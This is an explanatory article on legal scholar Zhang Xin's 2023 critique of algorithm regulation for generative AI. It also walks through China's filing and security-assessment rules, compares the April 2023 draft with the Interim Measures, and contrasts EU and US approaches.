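# Zhang Xin on China's 2023 generative AI measures and governance-type regulation

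## Who is Zhang Xin, and which rules existed when Zhang wrote?

Zhang Xin (张欣) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies how states regulate algorithms. In May 2023, *Modern Law Science* (现代法学), the journal of Southwest University of Political Science and Law, published Zhang's article *生成式人工智能的算法治理挑戰与治理型监管* ("Algorithmic governance challenges of generative AI and governance-type regulation"). Generative AI is software that writes text or makes pictures on request. Zhang (2023) argued that rules written for single-purpose systems fit the new general-purpose ones badly, and proposed a different model of regulation.

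China was drafting its first rules on generative AI in the same months. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, published a draft for comment in April 2023. Seven government bodies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in July. Both documents built on binding rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media that China had in place by early 2023. Those earlier rules are the Chinese background to Zhang's argument.

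### Zhang's post and earlier work

Zhang Xin teaches at the University of International Business and Economics (UIBE) in Beijing. *AI revolution*, a *China Daily* feature (Yang and Liu, 2024), introduced her as an associate professor of law there. Two other scholars named Zhang write about the same rules: Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, and Angela Huyue Zhang, who publishes in English on Chinese technology regulation. Neither wrote the 2023 article.

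Zhang published two articles on algorithms in late 2019, about three years before ChatGPT. One, *演算法解釋權與演算法治理路徑研究* ("The right to explanation of algorithms and paths of algorithm governance"), concerns a person's right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about them. Zhang argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains only a restricted and weakened version of this right. Other parts of the regulation strengthen it in enforcement, including the duty to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance, but Zhang still found the wording vague and the scope narrow. Zhang argued that a Chinese version should specify what the right is for, who can invoke it and what an explanation must contain, with the standard varying by field of use.

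The other 2019 article is titled "From algorithm crisis to algorithm trust" (从算法危机到算法信任). The legal scholar Huang lists it among the representative Chinese writings on how law can secure trust in algorithms. Its subtitle refers to "plural schemes" of governance and a "localised path" for China. The first phrase anticipates the 2023 proposal, one of whose three defining features is combining several regulatory methods.

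Zhang has also worked alongside industry. In November 2023 the AI working group of the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published a report on developing generative AI responsibly. Zhang is the only member from UIBE on the membership list in the World Internet Conference's *研究报告及共识文件* (2023) ("Research report and consensus document"). The group also included Zhang Linghan and staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, IBM and Intel. The report is good evidence of Zhang Xin's standing in Chinese policy circles, but not of her particular opinions, because the list does not attribute passages to individual members.

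### Generative AI and the three demands on algorithms

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or code in response to a user's request. The best-known early example, ChatGPT, answers questions put to it in ordinary language. Such products are built on a large pre-trained model, which is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters step by step until the model is good at predicting what comes next. This first round of training is expensive, but the developer or another company can then adapt the same model to many different tasks at far lower cost.

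According to the World Internet Conference report, OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion, roughly 1,500 times as many. The Pile, a dataset that many developers have used for pre-training, combines more than twenty collections, including Wikipedia, books and academic journals. The report also describes how models spread when companies send requests to someone else's model over the internet, or download an openly released one and modify it. Developers had already built eleven notable models on ChatGLM, an open Chinese model, for fields such as medicine, law, finance and education.

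This matters to a regulator because the firm that offers a service may not have trained its underlying model. An older system, such as one that ranks videos, usually has one operator and one purpose, and an official can ask that operator what the system does.

In the 2023 abstract, Zhang describes transparency, fairness and accountability as the core of algorithm regulation. These terms have more specific meanings in this literature than in everyday speech.

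Transparency concerns what outsiders can learn about how a system works. An Jincheng (2023), in *算法透明层次论* ("On the levels of algorithmic transparency"), distinguishes model-centred transparency, for people who want to understand the mechanism, from user-centred transparency, for users who mainly want to understand a result. A system may also be simple enough to understand directly, or need a separate explanation afterwards. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, passed in 2021, imposes a general duty of transparency. Anyone who uses personal information for automated decision-making must ensure that the decisions are transparent, and individuals can demand an explanation when a decision has a major effect on their rights. An considers the article too general to answer the practical questions.

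*算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* ("Types of algorithmic fairness and their institutional realisation") distinguishes fairness to individuals from fairness to groups, and also distinguishes fairness at the starting point, in the process and in the outcome. Yang and Liu mention an IBM team's report that computer-aided diagnosis was less reliable for Black patients than for white ones because the underlying data contained too few people from minority groups. In this case, a flaw at the starting point led to an unequal outcome even though no one had written a discriminatory rule.

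Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain a system's results and answer for any harm they cause. Scholars disagree about how it relates to transparency. Shen Weiwei, in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The myth of the algorithmic transparency principle"), treats transparency as regulation before the event and accountability as regulation after it, and prefers accountability. Shen thinks that opening up an algorithm is usually neither feasible nor necessary, so transparency should play only a supporting role. An would reply that transparency is worth having for its own sake, since it protects human dignity and checks those who hold power through algorithms. They disagree largely about whether transparency has this value of its own. Someone who values it only as a means of preventing harm has good reason to side with Shen whenever liability after the event prevents the harm more efficiently.

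### The recommendation and deep-synthesis provisions

Xu and Cheng (2022) report in *算法悖论与制度因应* ("The algorithm paradox and institutional responses") that 2021 is commonly seen as the first year of Chinese algorithm governance, and they call 2022 the year it took root. The CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September, according to *Translation*, the English version of the draft by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021). The final provisions, which the CAC issued with the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator, took effect on 1 March 2022.

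The recommendation rules cover more than their name suggests, including systems that generate content, personalise feeds, rank items, filter search results or allocate resources such as delivery orders. Zhang Linghan (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, calls them the world's first dedicated regulation of recommendation algorithms and traces them to worries about information bubbles, manipulation of public opinion, unfair competition and opaque decisions. The rules gave users the right to switch recommendations off, delete the tags a platform has attached to them, and receive an explanation when an algorithm significantly affects their interests. The right to an explanation is a limited form of what Zhang Xin had written about in 2019.

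The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", the regulators' neutral term for the technology behind deepfakes. The term includes using deep learning and similar methods to generate text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. The CAC and two ministries signed these provisions on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Most duties fall on the service provider, which must label synthetic content, detect and correct false information, and file its algorithms. Zhang Linghan also stresses that the provider has to manage the companies that supply its technology and the people who use its service, so the regulator reaches both groups through the provider.

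Article 17 of the deep-synthesis provisions lists "intelligent dialogue" and "intelligent writing" among the services that need a conspicuous label when they could mislead the public. A chatbot like ChatGPT therefore already fell under Chinese rules when Zhang wrote. Her complaint concerns how well these rules fit, since they treated a chatbot as another synthesis service with one responsible provider.

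### How filing and security assessment work

All of these rules include two procedures: algorithm filing, which registers an algorithm with the CAC, and security assessment, a safety review of the service. Both apply to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". Under regulations from 2018, this phrase covers forums, blogs, chat groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, and any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or can move people to a particular action. The test is a service's possible effect on the public, regardless of how advanced its algorithm is. *论新闻生产算法影响评估机制的构建* ("On building an impact-assessment mechanism for news-production algorithms") criticises the national rules for using this test because it leaves out other algorithms that newsrooms use.

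Under Articles 24 to 26 of the recommendation provisions, filing runs as follows:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its details in the CAC's online filing system. These are its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public.
2. The CAC or its provincial office checks the papers. If they are complete, it registers the algorithm within 30 working days, issues a filing number and publishes the entry. If they are incomplete, it refuses and gives its reasons within the same period.
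3. The provider displays the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public entry.
4. The provider reports any change to the filed details within ten working days, and cancels the filing within twenty working days of closing the service.

The deep-synthesis provisions adopt this procedure and extend it to "technical supporters", the companies that supply synthesis technology to a provider. Under the written rules, filing is a disclosure duty, not a licence, because the service is already running when the filing deadline arrives and the ground for refusal is an incomplete file. The provider must account for the algorithm itself in the self-assessment report, and ordinary users see only a short public version.

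Security assessment is older and follows the 2018 regulations. A provider must carry one out before it launches a covered service or adds a covered function, and again when new technology substantially changes the service. A large rise in users also triggers one, as does a spread of illegal content that existing safeguards have failed to stop, or a written demand from the authorities. The provider can do the work itself or hire an outside body. It checks, among other things, whether the service

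- has a named person in charge of security,
- verifies users' real identities and keeps logs,
- can block and remove illegal content,
- handles complaints, and
- can assist the police and regulators.

The provider then submits its report through a national online platform to the local cyberspace office and the police, who review the paperwork and can inspect the premises. The deep-synthesis provisions also require suppliers to assess tools for generating or editing faces, voices or other biometric information, and tools that depict sensitive objects or scenes touching on national security.

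Most of that checklist concerns the platform around the algorithm, such as accounts, logs, moderators and contact with the police, rather than what a model learned or how it behaves. According to Jia Kai's *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* ("Clarifying the logic of algorithm security and impact assessment"), this changed in February 2024, when a national standards committee published the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services*. That document covers the safety of the training data, the model and the provider's protective measures. Jia notes that it is not binding, but describes it as the first time a national body had set substantive requirements for what an AI security assessment should examine. If that is right, a Chinese company in the spring of 2023 could be required to give the state a security assessment of its chatbot when no national standard for a secure model existed.

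### From ChatGPT to the Interim Measures

The main events fell within nine months:

- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **10 January 2023:** The deep-synthesis provisions take effect.
- **11 April 2023:** The CAC publishes the April draft of the generative AI measures. Comments close on 10 May.
- **May 2023:** Zhang's article appears in the third issue of *Modern Law Science* for the year, on pages 108 to 123.
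- **13 July 2023:** The CAC and six other bodies publish the Interim Measures.
- **15 August 2023:** The Interim Measures take effect.

Zhang's article came out about two months before the Interim Measures, so it could not have assessed them. The April draft probably appeared late in her writing, given the time a law journal needs to edit and print an issue, and Zhang does not mention a draft in her abstract. Any comparison between her proposal and the final Measures comes from later readers, and the order of events alone cannot show that the drafters drew on her work.

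Zhang still held her general view after the Measures took effect. She told Yang and Liu for their January 2024 feature that generative AI "overturns the regulatory frameworks previously established based on narrow AI". She was explaining why so many governments had turned to AI regulation in 2023, and did not single out China's new rules for praise or blame.

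## Why does Zhang think generative AI strains existing regulation?

In the 2023 article, Zhang starts from four features of large pre-trained models: very large scale, a very large number of parameters, great ease of extension and a very wide range of uses. Zhang argues that together these features challenge algorithm regulation on every side, because they make transparency, fairness and accountability harder to secure. The article's Chinese and English abstracts describe the third feature slightly differently. The Chinese phrase (超级易扩展性) means extremely easy to extend, while the English phrase, "extraordinary scalability", could also mean that a model keeps improving as its developer makes it bigger. Ease of extension matters more to a regulator, since other companies will build on a model that is easy to extend.

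The abstracts give this diagnosis in a few sentences and do not link particular features to particular principles. The reasoning below for each principle is therefore reconstructed from Zhang's later writing and other scholars' work on similar models, and Zhang's own reasoning may have been different.

### Transparency

The number of parameters is the obvious difficulty. A bank's older credit-scoring program might weigh twenty facts about an applicant, and the bank can list each fact and its weight. No single one of GPT-3's billions of parameters corresponds to a rule that a person could read, so even if the developer published them all, an outsider would still not know why the model gave a particular answer. An distinguishes between systems that people can observe, systems they can break down into meaningful parts, and systems they can simulate by working through the calculation themselves.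 Nobody can simulate a model of this size by hand, and breaking it down into meaningful parts is hard.

The wide use of generative AI also creates a legal difficulty, because China's statutory transparency duty applies to automated decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan. A chatbot that explains a tax rule or drafts a letter usually makes no such decision, so its user has little legal basis for demanding transparency.

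Scale also complicates consent. *生成式AI对个人信息保护的挑战与风险规制* ("The challenge of generative AI to personal information protection and its risk regulation") describes large language models as a complete "technical black box", and argues that this makes it hard for developers to follow the rule that people must know about and agree to the use of their data. Chinese law lets a company process personal information that is already public, but only within a reasonable scope, which is hard to define for a model with no fixed purpose.

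Scholars of algorithms would dispute how much this weakening of transparency matters. An thinks that research on explainable AI has advanced fast enough to give transparency a technical basis. Shen, who would give transparency only a supporting role in regulating any algorithm, could answer that large models have weakened a principle that contributed little to regulation anyway. In that case, the loss would be smaller than Zhang's account implies.

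### Fairness

Zhang Xin's 2024 article on types of algorithmic fairness, *算法公平的类型构建与制度实现* (*Peking University Law Journal*, 中外法学), distinguishes between starting point, process and outcome, which helps to show what changes with a general model. A company that builds its own hiring system holds the data, designs the process and sees who gets the job, so it can compare the results for men and women. With a general model, any bias passes to every service built on it. The developer chose the training text but may not know that anyone will use the model to rank job applicants, while the recruiter sees the rankings but cannot inspect the text.

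Fairness is also harder to measure. A fairness test compares an outcome, such as loan approvals or job offers, across groups, but an open-ended conversation often has no single outcome to count.

These worries predate ChatGPT. In September 2022, two months before its release, Teng, Wang and Wang (2022) listed bias, toxicity and unfairness among the problems of general models in *通用模型的伦理与治理* ("Ethics and governance of general models"). In their view, people increasingly relate to the world through models built from data, so a slant in the data can affect many kinds of decisions.

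Zhang's 2024 article complicates her earlier diagnosis because it implies that part of the fairness problem would exist without generative AI. She finds China's fairness rules unsystematic, hard to apply and short of tools, with gaps for both specific and general-purpose AI. For both kinds, she proposes a ban on algorithmic discrimination as the minimum, with lists of protected characteristics that vary by case and change over time.

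### Accountability

The ease of extending generative AI models probably does the most damage to accountability. Liu Xuerong (2024), in *从失范到规范* ("From illegal to legal"), divides the industry into three layers: the base model, the specialised model built from it, and the service that people use. Liu finds that the legal position of each layer is unclear and that responsibility is poorly divided between them. Zhang has a similar concern. According to her university's introduction to the Yang and Liu interview, she wants a governance framework that fits the AI industry's value chain.

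A company that runs a service on someone else's model can explain its own instructions and filters, but not what the model learned. The model's developer could retrain it, but may never hear about a complaint. Liu proposes tracing responsibility back through the layers, which would work best when only one layer is at fault. A base model and a set of specialised training data may each pass their own tests and still produce bad answers when combined.

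### Three approaches from the AI 1.0 period

Zhang then compares the main ways of governing AI. The EU has a risk-based approach, China a subject-based one and the United States an application-based one. Zhang argues that all three took shape in the "1.0 era" of traditional AI, so none fits general-purpose models well, though their shortcomings differ.

The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four tiers by risk, as Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) describe in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"). It bans systems with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems need risk management, data governance and technical documentation. Limited-risk systems mainly have transparency duties, and all other systems count as minimal risk.

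Chinese regulation starts with the regulated party, which in the recommendation and deep-synthesis provisions is mainly the service provider, while US regulation starts with the field of use. Karman Lucero's *美国算法治理政策与实施进路* ("US algorithm governance: policies and paths of implementation") describes a decentralised US system in which federal, state and local bodies, courts, companies and non-profit groups deal with algorithms industry by industry.

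Zhang may place all three approaches in AI 1.0 because each relies on someone knowing in advance what a system is for and who runs it. An official who knows both can grade the system's risk, name the responsible party or send the matter to the right agency. Both are harder to know in advance for a general model, which one company might use to write poems and another to screen job applicants.

Several later Chinese articles reach similar conclusions. *生成式人工智能的数据治理与"囚笼"* ("Data governance and the 'cage' of generative AI", 2024) criticizes governance by application, by risk prevention and by public authority, three categories close to Zhang's. *Coupling Supervision of Generative Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Reflexive Law* makes this criticism only of the EU and the United States. *何以破解生成式人工智能监管的科林格里奇困境* ("How to resolve the Collingridge dilemma in generative AI regulation",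 2025) argues that existing regulation struggles because rule-making lags behind new versions of the technology and the usual tools fail to predict its risks. The Collingridge dilemma is that regulators know too little about a technology while it is still easy to control, and by the time they know enough, it is too entrenched to change. The articles show that others share Zhang's view, but they are weaker evidence that it is correct, because they analyze how rules are designed and don't count the harms that regulators missed.

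### An example: the hospital chatbot

The following example is invented and is not Zhang's. Firm A trains a general model. Firm B adapts it using medical texts and sells it to a hospital as a chatbot that books appointments and answers patients' questions. A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks what to take for a sore back. The chatbot recommends ibuprofen, which raises the risk of serious bleeding in people on warfarin, and the patient is badly hurt.

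Before ChatGPT, the European Commission's original 2021 proposal took a risk-based approach that graded a system by its intended purpose. If Firm B had sold the chatbot as a tool for advising on treatment, it would probably have counted as a high-risk medical device, and Firm B would have had to test and document it before selling it. If Firm B had sold it as a booking assistant that also handles general questions, its main duty would have been to tell patients that they were talking to a machine, even though patients would still have asked it about painkillers. Firm A's model had no declared purpose, so it had no obvious risk tier.

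A Chinese official in the spring of 2023 would have started by looking for the provider. This is practical because the provider also answers for its suppliers, so there is someone to handle the complaint. But the provider could be Firm B or the hospital, and neither can retrain Firm A's model. The filing and security assessment requirements might not apply, since a chatbot that discusses back pain with one patient at a time is unlikely to shape public opinion. Even if they did, the 2018 security checklist would not have uncovered a dangerous drug combination.

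American regulators would start from medicine. The Food and Drug Administration already regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients, and negligence law already applies to hospitals, so this approach brings the most relevant expertise to the case. But it handles Firm A poorly, because Firm A also sells its model to banks, schools and law firms, and each sector's regulator sees only the part of the business in its own field. If the fault lies in the base model, no agency is responsible for finding out whether a pharmacy's app is giving the same advice.

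If Firm A had updated its model a week before the patient asked, Firm B's tests might already have been out of date, even if Firm B had carried them out thoroughly and honestly.

### Are the risks new?

In the January 2024 interview, Zhang told Yang and Liu that generative AI's risks are "inherently dynamic" because people can use it in many settings. She said it amplifies familiar problems, including privacy violations, threats to data security and algorithmic bias, and makes them harder to detect and remedy. In her view, it also brings new risks that become apparent only when someone deploys it in a new setting. Yang and Liu's examples include lost jobs, false information and "hallucination", in which a model presents something untrue as fact. In 2023, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to help write a brief and filed fictitious legal research with a court.

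In *Logic and Pathways of Content Governance of Generative AI*, Zhang Yan and Zhang Cicheng report that scholars are divided, with one camp seeing no new risks and wanting lenient regulation. They cite Zhang Xin's 2023 article, but their own criticism is that the rules are fragmented and poorly connected.

The sceptics have a reasonable case that these harms predate generative AI. People got dangerous medical advice from leaflets, websites and tired doctors long before they got it from chatbots, and recommendation systems were already spreading false information. Yang and Liu cite a database in which AI incidents rose eightfold after 2016, but that period includes six years before ChatGPT, so the figure cannot show how much generative AI added.

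However, Zhang's diagnosis requires only that the responsible party be harder to find or the risk harder to predict, not that the harm be new. In the hospital case, the patient's injury is a familiar one, but the division of knowledge and control between Firm A, Firm B and the hospital is much less familiar. Firm B cannot write a full specification for a model that will answer any question a patient types. Product law already covers older supply chains, such as carmakers buying brakes from other firms, but a carmaker can specify what a brake must do and test it against the specification. This difference seems a better ground for Zhang's claim that general-purpose models need different rules than the novelty of the harms.

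*中國人工智能立法* ("China's AI legislation"), a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, objects to working from such lists. It argues that lawmakers who list risks tend to treat AI as uniform and ignore differences in capability and setting. It attributes many of the listed risks to a mismatch between 能 and 智, roughly what a system can do and how much judgement it has. The hospital chatbot fits that description because it is fluent enough to advise patients but lacks the judgement to do so safely. Like Zhang's work, the essay considers the settings in which AI is used, but it gives less reason to sort risks into old and new.

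### Do the three labels oversimplify?

Zhang Xin's labels are easier to dispute than the diagnosis, because other readers of China's rules have found all three approaches in them. Asia Society's *China's Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* infers a risk-based approach in which the government's first priority is to keep control of information, although no regulation formally sets out such a framework. Xu and Zhang Limei also say that the recommendation, deep-synthesis and generative AI rules grade by category and risk, but complain that the grading is too rough to apply consistently. Zhang Linghan describes regulators who step in when particular applications start to cause public concern. In *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, Zou and Zhang quote a description of China as the first country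 with detailed, binding rules on some of the most common AI applications.

The step in the Chinese rules that allocates duties can still fairly be called "subject-based". But the drafters chose an application to regulate before that step, and the duty to file depends on a service's effects, regardless of who runs it.

Lucero's account and some recent state laws support Zhang's label for the American approach, but California's SB 53 does not fit it. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* mentions Californian rules on AI replicas of people and on discrimination in AI-assisted employment decisions, both of which regulate particular uses of AI. It also mentions SB 53, which came after Zhang's article and gives large AI developers duties to reduce risk. Because that law regulates developers, it would be subject-based in Zhang's terms. The paper leaves open whether such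 state laws will survive federal attempts to override them.

Scholars who ask other questions classify countries differently. Ling Bin and Ma Runyi (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* ("Paternal prevention, guardian supervision and companion regulation"), compare legal tools, administrative structure, the role of courts and the room for local experiments. They describe the EU as a strict parent and the United States as a night watchman, and they group China with the United Kingdom as a "companion" that works alongside companies. A World Internet Conference survey of AI legislation associates the EU with fundamental rights, the United States with flexibility and China with categories and tiers. Zhang's scheme is more useful for identifying where an official looks first than for describing everything a country does.

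### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU offers a direct test of Zhang's criticism, because it changed its law while scholars were making that criticism. The final AI Act of 2024 kept the four risk tiers and added a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act's timetable let the Commission start fining model developers a year later, and gave developers until August 2027 to bring models already on the market into compliance.

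Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering.

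In the hospital case, Firm A would now have its own duties, whatever Firm B said the chatbot was for. Firm B would have a right to information about the model's limits, at least if Firm A had not released the model openly. This answers much of the objection that a risk-based law cannot classify a model with no fixed purpose. It also suggests that legislators can extend an approach from the AI 1.0 period without replacing it, which counts against the stronger reading of Zhang's argument, that general-purpose models require a new type of regulation.

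The new chapter does not settle who compensates the patient, and it leaves much of Xu and Zhang Limei's criticism unanswered. They argue that fixed tiers are a poor fit for a changing technology, because the same system can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and because a risk can fall as a technology matures. Self-driving cars, for example, might deserve a high-risk label now and a lower one later. The 10²⁵ threshold has a similar weakness. The Commission can revise it and can designate models that fall below it, but the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor predictor of whether a hospital will use it to advise someone on warfarin.

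## What changed between the April draft and the Interim Measures, and did innovation or control gain?

The CAC's April draft had 21 articles, and the Interim Measures that replaced it have 24. Most of the changes favoured companies. The final text excludes research and internal use, requires effort in several places where the draft required a guarantee, and adds clauses promoting the industry. But it keeps the political limits on content and tightens a few controls.

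Cai Peng's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023) ("Comparison of the Interim Measures"), from the law firm Zhong Lun, prints the two texts side by side. The main differences are these:

| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Art. 2: serving the public in China; research and internal use fall outside |
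| Issuing bodies | The CAC | The CAC and six others |
| Promotion of the industry | Art. 3 | Arts. 3, 5, 6 and 16 |
| Training data | Art. 7: guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7: take effective measures to improve them |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): output must be true and accurate | Art. 4(5): take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| User identity | Art. 9: require users' real identities | No clause |
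| Bad output | Art. 15: prevent a repeat within three months | Art. 14: stop, delete and correct illegal content promptly, and report it |
| Security assessment and filing | Art. 6: every public service, before launch | Art. 17: services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Art. 20: up to termination of the service, with a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: up to suspension, with no fine |

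### Scope and the seven issuing bodies

The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. A tool used only inside a company was arguably outside its scope, but a firm building a chatbot for later release had reason to think that the rules already applied during development. The Measures exclude companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without serving the public in China. In *平衡与发展* ("Balance and development"), Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin (2023) of the law firm Han Kun expect this exclusion to greatly reduce the compliance burden during development and to reassure firms that want AI for their own staff.

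Neither text defines "the public". Angela Huyue Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the exclusion as exempting a wide range of applications meant for enterprises, institutions and universities. Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argue that in Chinese law the public can include companies, and that the test is whether the provider's users are fixed in advance. A model that one bank buys for its own employees is exempt on either reading. A programming interface open to any business that registers is a harder case, but Abiri and Huang probably have the better argument, because Article 22 counts firms that offer services through such interfaces as providers.

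Article 20 is new and extends control. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, connect this article with the sale of ChatGPT logins on the shopping site Taobao, which gave people in China access to a service that did not accept Chinese registrations.

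The CAC published the draft alone. According to the order that issued the Measures, the CAC adopted the final text on 23 May 2023, thirteen days after comments closed. Six other bodies agreed to it: the National Development and Reform Commission, the broadcasting regulator, and the ministries responsible for education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security. Angela Huyue Zhang describes the commission and the science and industry ministries, which all promote AI, as counterweights to the CAC, whose predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Under Article 16, each department supervises generative AI within its own remit.

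### Clauses promoting the industry

The draft already had one such clause, Article 3, which supported home-grown innovation in basic AI technology and encouraged the use of "secure and trustworthy" software and data. Kawashima Fujio (2025), in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* ("The balance point between 'regulation and innovation' in China's generative AI regulation"), notes that both phrases appear in Chinese industrial policy, where they usually signal a preference for domestic products.

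The Interim Measures go further than the April draft in supporting innovation. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and adopts "inclusive and prudent" regulation, which means giving a new industry room while intervening where risks are serious. Article 5 supports cooperation between companies, universities and other bodies. Article 6 promotes shared computing power, public platforms for training data and domestic work on chips. These clauses mostly use verbs such as "encourage", "support" and "promote", so a company could enforce little in them.

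Several commentators also point to Article 1, which now lists the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress among the legal bases of the Measures. In *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, published the day the Measures appeared, Jia and Wang (2023) take the addition as a sign that the government wanted to avoid stifling innovation. But Article 1 also gained a new purpose, safeguarding national security and the public interest, so the changes to it are weak evidence for either side.

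### Data, accuracy and identity

Article 7 of the April draft required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and objective, which no company that trains on billions of web pages can do. The Measures instead require providers to improve the data. They also add a requirement that any base model a provider uses come from a lawful source, which matters to firms that build on someone else's model. Kawashima concludes that developers' duties increased in some areas and decreased in others.

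The change to the output rules matters more. Read strictly, the draft would have made every hallucination a breach. The Measures instead require effective steps, suited to the type of service, to make output more accurate and reliable. They still ban "false and harmful" information, but the draft banned all false information.

Deleting the identity clause changed less than it seems to. Kawashima points out that Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law already makes network operators ask for users' real identities, and that this duty continues wherever that law applies. The 2018 security assessment also covers identity verification, so a chatbot that needs an assessment still has to address it. Jia and Wang, by contrast, thought that users could now technically stay anonymous, and Abiri and Huang call the deletion a clear win for technology companies and privacy advocates. Companies gained more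 from the removal of the draft's ban on profiling users from what they type, although the Measures do forbid collecting unnecessary personal information.

Readers disagree about whether the inspection rules became stricter. Article 17 of the draft required providers to supply, on request, descriptions of their training data, labelling rules, algorithms and technical systems. Article 19 of the Measures requires an explanation of similar matters plus "necessary" technical and data support. Kawashima calls this a partial relaxation, but Sun and Zeng call it stricter because they think a provider must now hand over the actual data and algorithms. The wording does not quite require that, though "data support" can mean more than a description. The Measures also add a requirement that officials keep confidential any trade secrets they learn.

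### Penalties, and what stayed

Dropping the fine saved large companies little, since the maximum was 100,000 yuan, about $14,000 at the time. Regulators can still suspend a service, which could cost the owner of a popular chatbot far more. They can also impose penalties under other laws, including fines of up to one million yuan under the Personal Information Protection Law for firms that refuse to correct a violation.

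The content rules changed little. The draft required output to "embody" the core socialist values, a Party list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. Article 4 of the Measures requires providers and users to "uphold" them. Both texts prohibit inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, and spreading ethnic hatred or pornography. The final version drops the draft's catch-all ban on content that might disrupt economic or social order and ties the prohibitions to existing law, which Kawashima thinks makes them more predictable. It also adds prohibitions on harming national security and the country's image.

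Providers are still responsible for what their systems generate. The draft called them producers of the generated content, a new term with no legal definition. Article 9 of the Measures calls them "network information content producers", a category from 2019 rules on online content. Sun and Zeng find the 2019 category clearer but an awkward fit, since a user's request prompts each output. The Measures also keep the duty to label synthetic images and video, and still require security assessment and algorithm filing, but for a narrower group of services.

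### An example: a chatbot from testing to complaint

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a chatbot, tests it on its own staff, opens it to the public and then receives a report that the chatbot wrote a text praising a terrorist attack. The application of each article to this invented case is an interpretation.

Under the April draft, a cautious company testing a chatbot in-house would have followed the training-data and labelling rules from the start, because it was developing a product for the public. The Measures don't apply while only its staff use the chatbot, though data protection and copyright law do. The company should still keep records of its training data, because Article 7 governs that data once the chatbot launches, and inspectors can ask where it came from.

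The April draft would have required companies to complete a security assessment and algorithm filing before opening a service to the public, even for a chatbot that only planned holidays. They would also have had to check users' identities. The Interim Measures require the assessment and filing only for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, so a company first has to decide whether its service can do either. A chatbot that discusses the news with anyone probably can. Jia and Wang noticed that the word "before" had disappeared from this article, but the 2018 rules separately require the assessment before launch. For all services, companies must sign a service agreement with registered users, publish the service's intended uses and set up a complaints channel with stated response times.

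**Receiving the report.** Under the draft, the company would have had to stop and filter the text and then, within three months, use retraining or similar methods to prevent a repeat. Under the Measures, it must promptly stop generating and transmitting the text, remove it, correct the problem through retraining or other means, and report to the authorities. The Measures drop the three-month deadline but add the duty to report. If a user deliberately provoked the text, the company can issue a warning, restrict functions, or suspend or terminate service, whereas the draft allowed only suspension or termination. The company must also keep records and report the user.

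Suppose instead that the chatbot had given the wrong date for a battle. The draft treated this as false content, which would have triggered the three-month deadline. Article 14 of the Measures does not apply, because a wrong date is not illegal content. For a company whose model makes thousands of small mistakes a day, this may be the most valuable change in the text. The draft required companies only to adjust an existing model, which costs less than training a base model, the expense Angela Huyue Zhang emphasises when explaining why the deadline mattered. The draft's harder demand was that the same content never come back.

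### Why did the text change?

Companies and scholars objected to the draft within weeks. Kawashima cites a conference at Renmin University in late April 2023 where Wu Mengyi, a vice-president of Baidu, argued that requiring accurate content conflicted with how the technology works, and that regulators should concentrate on unlawful uses. Cheng Ying, an engineer at a research institute under the industry ministry, made a similar objection. At a seminar that Abiri and Huang describe, Su Yu of the People's Public Security University counted six overlapping layers of security protection in the draft, some redundant. Others wanted caution, including the criminal law scholar Liu Yanhong, who warned that ChatGPT could produce false information that evades monitoring, and that biased answers could erode trust and lead to unrest.

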